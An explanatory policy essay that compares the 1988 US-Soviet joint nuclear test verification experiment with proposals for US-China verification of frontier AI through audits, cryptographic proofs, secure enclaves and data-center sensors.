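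The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification. That is plausible, though the measurements probably mattered less than the access to the Soviet site. Washington had demanded inspectors and a cable there, and once Moscow had allowed both, Washington found it hard to keep refusing to ratify. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

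The last Soviet test took place seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so American inspectors never used the cable on a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

### Two kinds of distrust

When an inspector uses measuring equipment in another country, the host must be sure that the device reveals only what the treaty allows, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not altered it. Measures that reassure one side can worry the other. For example, if Soviet engineers had taken the American recorder apart overnight to look for hidden sensors, the Americans would have had good reason not to trust it afterward.

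The host had good reason to worry, because a cable so close to a nuclear device can pick up the electromagnetic pulse of the explosion. A detailed recording of that pulse could reveal how the weapon works. Engineers can block that part of the signal, but the host then has to trust the blocking circuit.

Accuracy also depended on details that a host might prefer to hide. At a yield near 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between the explosion and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine. Placing the nuclear device at one end of its canister could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The inspectors therefore had to learn part of the test's layout. An inspector reading power meters at a data center would likewise need to know about software that the developer wants to keep private.

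The two sides also had to agree on how to interpret the recording. In an earlier American test with a known yield of 62 kilotons, data from a 4.5-millisecond window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. A narrower window, which analysts chose from experience with similar rock, gave 60. An inspector who could pick the window after seeing the data could make a permitted test look like a violation.

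In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. This was a stricter version of the host's problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries learn to make a warhead, so Norwegian inspectors could not look at raw measurements of one. Engineers from the two countries therefore designed an "information barrier", a device that takes a sensitive measurement but displays only a yes or no.

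Inside the barrier, a detector records the gamma rays coming from a sealed container. A small computer checks their energies against criteria both sides have agreed on, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors see the result as a green or red light, but never see the data.

That protects the host but makes the inspectors' problem worse, because a rigged box whose light always turned green would look the same from outside. Inspectors can test the box on harmless radioactive sources, including some that should fail. They can also ask for several copies. If the host supplies ten, the inspectors can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. They would have a 90 percent chance of taking apart a single rigged box, and if two or more were rigged, they would be certain to take apart at least one. This assumes that the inspectors would recognize a rigged part,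 which is much easier with a simple circuit than with a modern processor.

A similar barrier could let an inspector check whether a training run had exceeded a compute limit without seeing the developer's code. But if inspectors could change the limit and ask again, each yes-or-no answer could halve the range of possible sizes for the run, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The two governments would therefore have to agree on a fixed question before anyone installed the device.

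### Why the governments paid for equipment

In 1988, both governments showed real demand for verification by committing test sites, staff and equipment specifically to settle a dispute over a stalled treaty. Better relations gave them an opportunity to revive it. They did not have to negotiate the treaty's limit at the same time, because they had agreed on 150 kilotons in 1974.

The US and the Soviet Union could also move quickly because the equipment already existed. Eight months passed between the Washington summit and the Nevada explosion. New on-chip devices are still years away, so a similar opportunity between the US and China could pass before engineers have anything to test.

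In 1986, two years before the governments' joint test, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that employed Paine, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. The next year, members of Congress proposed 12 more stations under the US Geological Survey. The White House rejected the idea while criticizing seismologists for having no data from inside the Soviet Union. By then, the private stations had shown that the Soviet government would accept American instruments on its territory, which a laboratory study could not have shown.

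CORRTEX is an encouraging precedent for reusing technology, because American engineers had developed it about a decade before Reagan proposed it for the treaty. But it was never a tool for restricting Soviet trade, and it could not disable a Soviet weapon. Beijing would have more to fear from a device made for export enforcement. Its internet regulator has alleged that Nvidia's chips contain location and shutdown functions.

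Export controls had already obstructed nuclear verification. In 1979, during negotiations on a complete test ban, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then Washington had tightened controls on technology transfers in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment. Export controls could also block American verification devices for Chinese data centers if the devices contained advanced processors, unless Washington wrote an exemption in advance.

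### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

| | Nuclear tests in 1988 | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few dozen explosions a year at most | More than 20 million frontier chips |
| Owners | Two governments | Mostly private companies |
| Supply of equipment | State laboratories and their contractors | A commercial supply chain across several countries |
| Period to monitor | Milliseconds, announced in advance | Months or years of continuous use |
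| Limit | 150 kilotons | None signed |

The experiment's methods would be hard to apply on the scale of the AI industry. Flying in 130,000 pounds of equipment was reasonable for a single explosion, and weapons scientists could stand next to the equipment until shortly before the blast. Nobody can watch every server that closely. Many companies also handle a chip before it reaches a data center, and each of them could alter it or be suspected of altering it. The US and China could more easily copy the experiment on a single cluster in each country. In 2026, Chinese and Western researchers proposed developing verification equipment jointly.

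Verification equipment that runs continuously gives the host far more opportunities to cheat. The cable had to work once, for a few milliseconds, and the explosion destroyed it. A device in a data center would have to resist tampering for years, through repairs and software updates, while the host physically controlled the building.

Seismic waves from a 150-kiloton explosion register on seismometers around the world, so each government could detect large secret tests without the other's help. Training an AI model sends out no such signal, and satellite images are a poor substitute.

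An error of 30 percent in measuring a nuclear test was tolerable in 1988 because a test somewhat over 150 kilotons would have brought little military advantage. Nobody can say whether the same error would be acceptable in measuring an AI training run, because governments have not decided how large a run they want to prevent.

To handle similar uncertainty about stricter nuclear limits, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the two countries could start with a cap of 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, but install the network needed for a cap of 1 or 2 kilotons. After some years, they could lower the cap to whatever level the network had proved able to verify. Governments could likewise start with a high compute cap and lower it as their verification equipment improved. They would have less time than the nuclear negotiators, though, because the compute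 cap would have to keep falling as algorithms improved just to keep the same models out of reach.

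## A 2026 verification plan by Chinese and Western researchers

On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on how the United States and China could check each other's commitments on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih and colleagues, also considers how engineers could develop verification tools that both sides trust. The researchers have no mandate from either government. Some of the approaches they discuss depend on AI chips much more than others.

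### Who wrote it

The paper has 12 authors. Saad Siddiqui works at its publisher, the Safe AI Forum, a US-based organization that organizes meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists. Lu Chuanying contributes to an AI project at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Wang Dong is an international relations scholar at Peking University. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risks at Cambridge, and Christoph Winter founded the Institute for Law & AI.

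None of them speaks for a government. Shih and colleagues present the paper as support for dialogue and say workable arrangements will require involving public authorities and industry. But Chinese research institutions tend to be closer to the state than Western ones. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay from 2026, Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author's position is independent or directed by the state. That closeness makes the paper slightly more informative about Beijing, since Chinese scholars would probably not sign a paper on mutual verification if the subject were off limits.

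### From a goal to a claim

Shih and colleagues examine how governments can turn a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check. One such goal is keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, but the goal as stated is too broad for an inspector to measure.

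A checkable version must specify the models, the test and the pass mark. For example, each government could declare that every model its companies offer to the public gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in a thousand questions of an agreed type. If a model answered 3,000 randomly chosen questions without giving a dangerous answer, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that it met the standard, because a model that failed one time in a thousand would have a 5 percent chance (0.999^3000) of passing.

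A terrorist who made 2,000 independent attempts on a model with that failure rate would still have an 86 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Negotiators might want a stricter standard, or a test in which experts try to trick the model. The claim also covers only models that companies run for the public, not copies that someone has downloaded and altered. That is a large gap, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models.

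Even a well-written claim leaves doubts about whether the test was honest, whether the inspectors could run it without learning trade secrets, and whether the public is using the model that passed.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They call the three complementary and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. Researchers have been working on all three for several years.

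| Approach | Typical methods | Readiness in late 2026 | Dependence on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Audits, inspectors, interviews, shared tests | In use inside some companies, but not between rivals | None |
| Proof | Cryptographic proofs, secure enclaves, repeated computations | Pilots and small demonstrations | None for some methods, heavy for others |
| Infrastructure | Sensors in data centers, a jointly trusted computing site | Prototypes and designs | Mostly on devices around the chips |

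Oversight relies on people who have access and know what to look for. In the biology example, outside experts would write the questions, watch the test and interview the staff. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua researcher Dong argues for verifiable safety and favors replicable tests by third parties. A second team can repeat such a test without relying on the first team's honesty, though someone still has to give both teams access.

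Proof-based methods could reduce the access that inspectors need. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and convince another party that the result is correct, without showing the data. With a technique called a zero-knowledge proof, the biology test might work like this:

1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.
2. Inspectors send questions that the developer has not seen before.
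3. The developer returns the answers, along with a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced them.
4. The inspectors check the proof on their own computer.

This works on any chip because the inspectors rely on the mathematics rather than the hardware, but it takes a lot of computation. In 2024 a research system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per answer, and proving 3,000 answers would occupy 100 similar machines for 24 days. Faster methods would shorten this, but proving a whole training run would take far more computation.

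Zero-knowledge proofs also leave the test questions visible to the developer, who could train the next model to pass. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs an agreed program and keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner, so it can hide both the questions and the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried privacy-preserving methods in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. An enclave is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its security depends on the chip and on whoever made its keys. A Chinese inspector using an enclave on an Nvidia chip would again have to trust Nvidia.

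Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. That is true in principle and for modest computations, but it doesn't mean a government could soon use such a proof on the largest models.

Infrastructure-based verification builds the means of checking into data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a scheme that would put simple devices, built only for verification, in each country's data centers. The two governments would also set up a data center that both had verified, where they could analyze private records without exposing them. The Oxford researchers think such a scheme could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

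In the biology example, the devices could help show that the servers answering the public were running the model that had passed the test. They would matter even more for a limit on training, where a shared site could rerun samples of declared work. Neither the devices nor the site requires a new AI chip. The scheme would create demand for secure sensors and a trusted building, and perhaps for existing chips to put in the building.

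Engineers are working on many of these methods at once. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs, repeated computations and physical sensors. Six months later, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded in an overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), that the tools were not ready to deploy.

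### Lessons from nuclear cooperation

Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation, and several of them have written elsewhere about nuclear and military precedents. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the 1988 nuclear test experiment as evidence that rivals can develop verification methods together. Siddiqui, giving his personal views in an interview (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Global Perspectives*, 2026), compared AI verification with nuclear arms control and the Open Skies agreement.

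The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It required sensors that all members could buy commercially and limited photographs to a resolution of about 30 centimeters. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight and get copies of the photographs. An AI sensor could follow the same rules, with commercially available parts, a fixed limit on detail, and a copy of every reading for the host country. But China never joined the treaty, and the United States left it in 2020.

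The United States and China have some experience of their own with verification. In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, on arms control verification and ways to protect and track nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for safeguarding material at a research institute near Beijing. The next year a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended.

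The cooperation did achieve something. The two governments later returned to nuclear security, and in 2016 they opened a training center for it in Beijing. But the specialists could not protect their work from a political scandal, even though the work served both countries. A joint AI project would be at least as vulnerable to scandal, since American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models.

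In the 1990s, China also asked the United States for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States had an interest in safer Chinese weapons but refused because the technology could reveal too much about American warheads. American officials had been more open with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They publicly described the general idea of the locks, partly in the hope that the Soviets would build their own. Ding has studied how rivals share this kind of safety technology.

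Describing an idea is much less risky than sharing a design built into a weapon, and the same distinction applies to AI. American researchers can publish a method for timing a signal or proving a computation, and Chinese engineers can build their own version. A security feature deep inside an Nvidia processor is more like the lock that Washington refused to share, because Chinese engineers could not fully check it without learning how the processor works. This favors separate devices over on-chip features, at least for the first joint projects.

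### Research that both sides could trust

Bucknall and Siddiqui consider the risks that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They find verification a relatively suitable subject for such research. A better power sensor does not make AI models more capable, and a method that hides secrets from an inspector can also hide them from a research partner.

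The risk of harm is harder to avoid, because engineers test security equipment by trying to break it. If an American and a Chinese team found a flaw in a widely used Nvidia chip, each government would learn how to attack data centers around the world. The teams could avoid this by working on prototypes built and used only for testing. The prototypes could contain simple, well-documented parts, and both teams could publish the flaws they found.

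Publishing the design would make it easier for Beijing to trust and for American engineers to share legally. Under US export rules, giving a Chinese engineer controlled technology counts as an export even if the conversation takes place in California, but the rules generally do not cover published research.

Joint testing needs a place where both teams can work. Xiao recommends a joint technical working group and meetings online or in third countries, where experts could speak without fearing that taking part would hurt their careers or future travel. China Focus suggests Singapore, which hosted a 2025 conference on AI safety research, as a host acceptable to both sides. Meetings there are easy to arrange, but a laboratory would be harder because exporters have needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore since November 2026. Commerce officials could delay a neutral test site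 until they were satisfied that Chinese visitors would not misuse it.

China had no part in designing Nvidia's monitoring tool or drafting the US Chip Security Act. That is normal for export enforcement, since governments don't ask the targets of enforcement to help design it. In a joint project, by contrast, each side could reject a component, and neither would control the only server.

The abstract of the paper by Shih and colleagues calls for "mutually acceptable arrangements" and research that both countries trust. It neither endorses nor rejects devices made for export enforcement, but a finished enforcement device would have trouble meeting either condition, even if some of its methods were suitable.

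### Interest and reluctance in China

Several Chinese scholars have written about verification. Dong's article supports tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, treats transparency and verification as obstacles on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons. The two views are compatible because a company can keep records of a commercial model far more easily than a military can open its command system to inspection.

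The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including autonomous self-replication. That September, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urged states to support independent research on verification, and named audits, software records and features on AI chips among the possible methods. Prominent Chinese scientists were therefore willing to discuss verification on chips ten months before their government questioned Nvidia about the H20.

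Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay on those proposals, suggests that states enforce standards on each other with incentives and penalties, such as making market access conditional on compliance. Scientists and governments could disagree on this point, because Beijing would see a resemblance to American export controls, whatever the scientists intended.

Official Chinese statements are more general. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July for "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI wants a treaty and selected the statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. In context, Xi was probably asking countries to monitor AI on their own territory. A government can want that and still refuse to show foreigners the results.

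*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) covers China's record on arms control, which is also mixed. China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1996 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban, it accepted on-site inspections in principle but fought to make them difficult to trigger. Under the compromise, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an inspection.

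Xiao's article is useful evidence because it discusses practical cooperation and comes from a leading Chinese research center. Xiao proposes incident reporting, emergency contacts and shared evaluation methods, but does not mention verification or chips. Xiao considers the main obstacles "less technical than political", and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao also faults Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

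Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now, and proposes that each country advance AI safety separately. This "AI safety in parallel" would suit both governments' present caution. Like the exchanges of safety practices that MacCarthy and Schonander favor, it would create little direct demand for verification hardware. Chinese and American engineers could still develop compatible methods separately, as American officials once hoped the Soviet Union would develop its own weapon locks.

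### Who would pay

Private money has paid for much of the unofficial contact. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held 14 dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. China Focus reports that the series was funded by private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. This independence has helped the dialogues continue through bad periods in official relations. Their most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, which would help treaty drafters but is far from being a working verification device.

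There is no public record of either government paying for American and Chinese engineers to build verification equipment together. British public money has supported research on devices that rivals could trust, but not jointly between the US and China. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together. Neither government has publicly adopted the idea.

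A foundation could pay for a small start, such as a few sensors, a rack of older chips and two teams trying to fool the sensors. It could not license advanced chips for a neutral laboratory or protect a Chinese engineer from an espionage investigation. The researchers would need official support for those, like the support the nuclear laboratories had in the 1990s but longer lasting.
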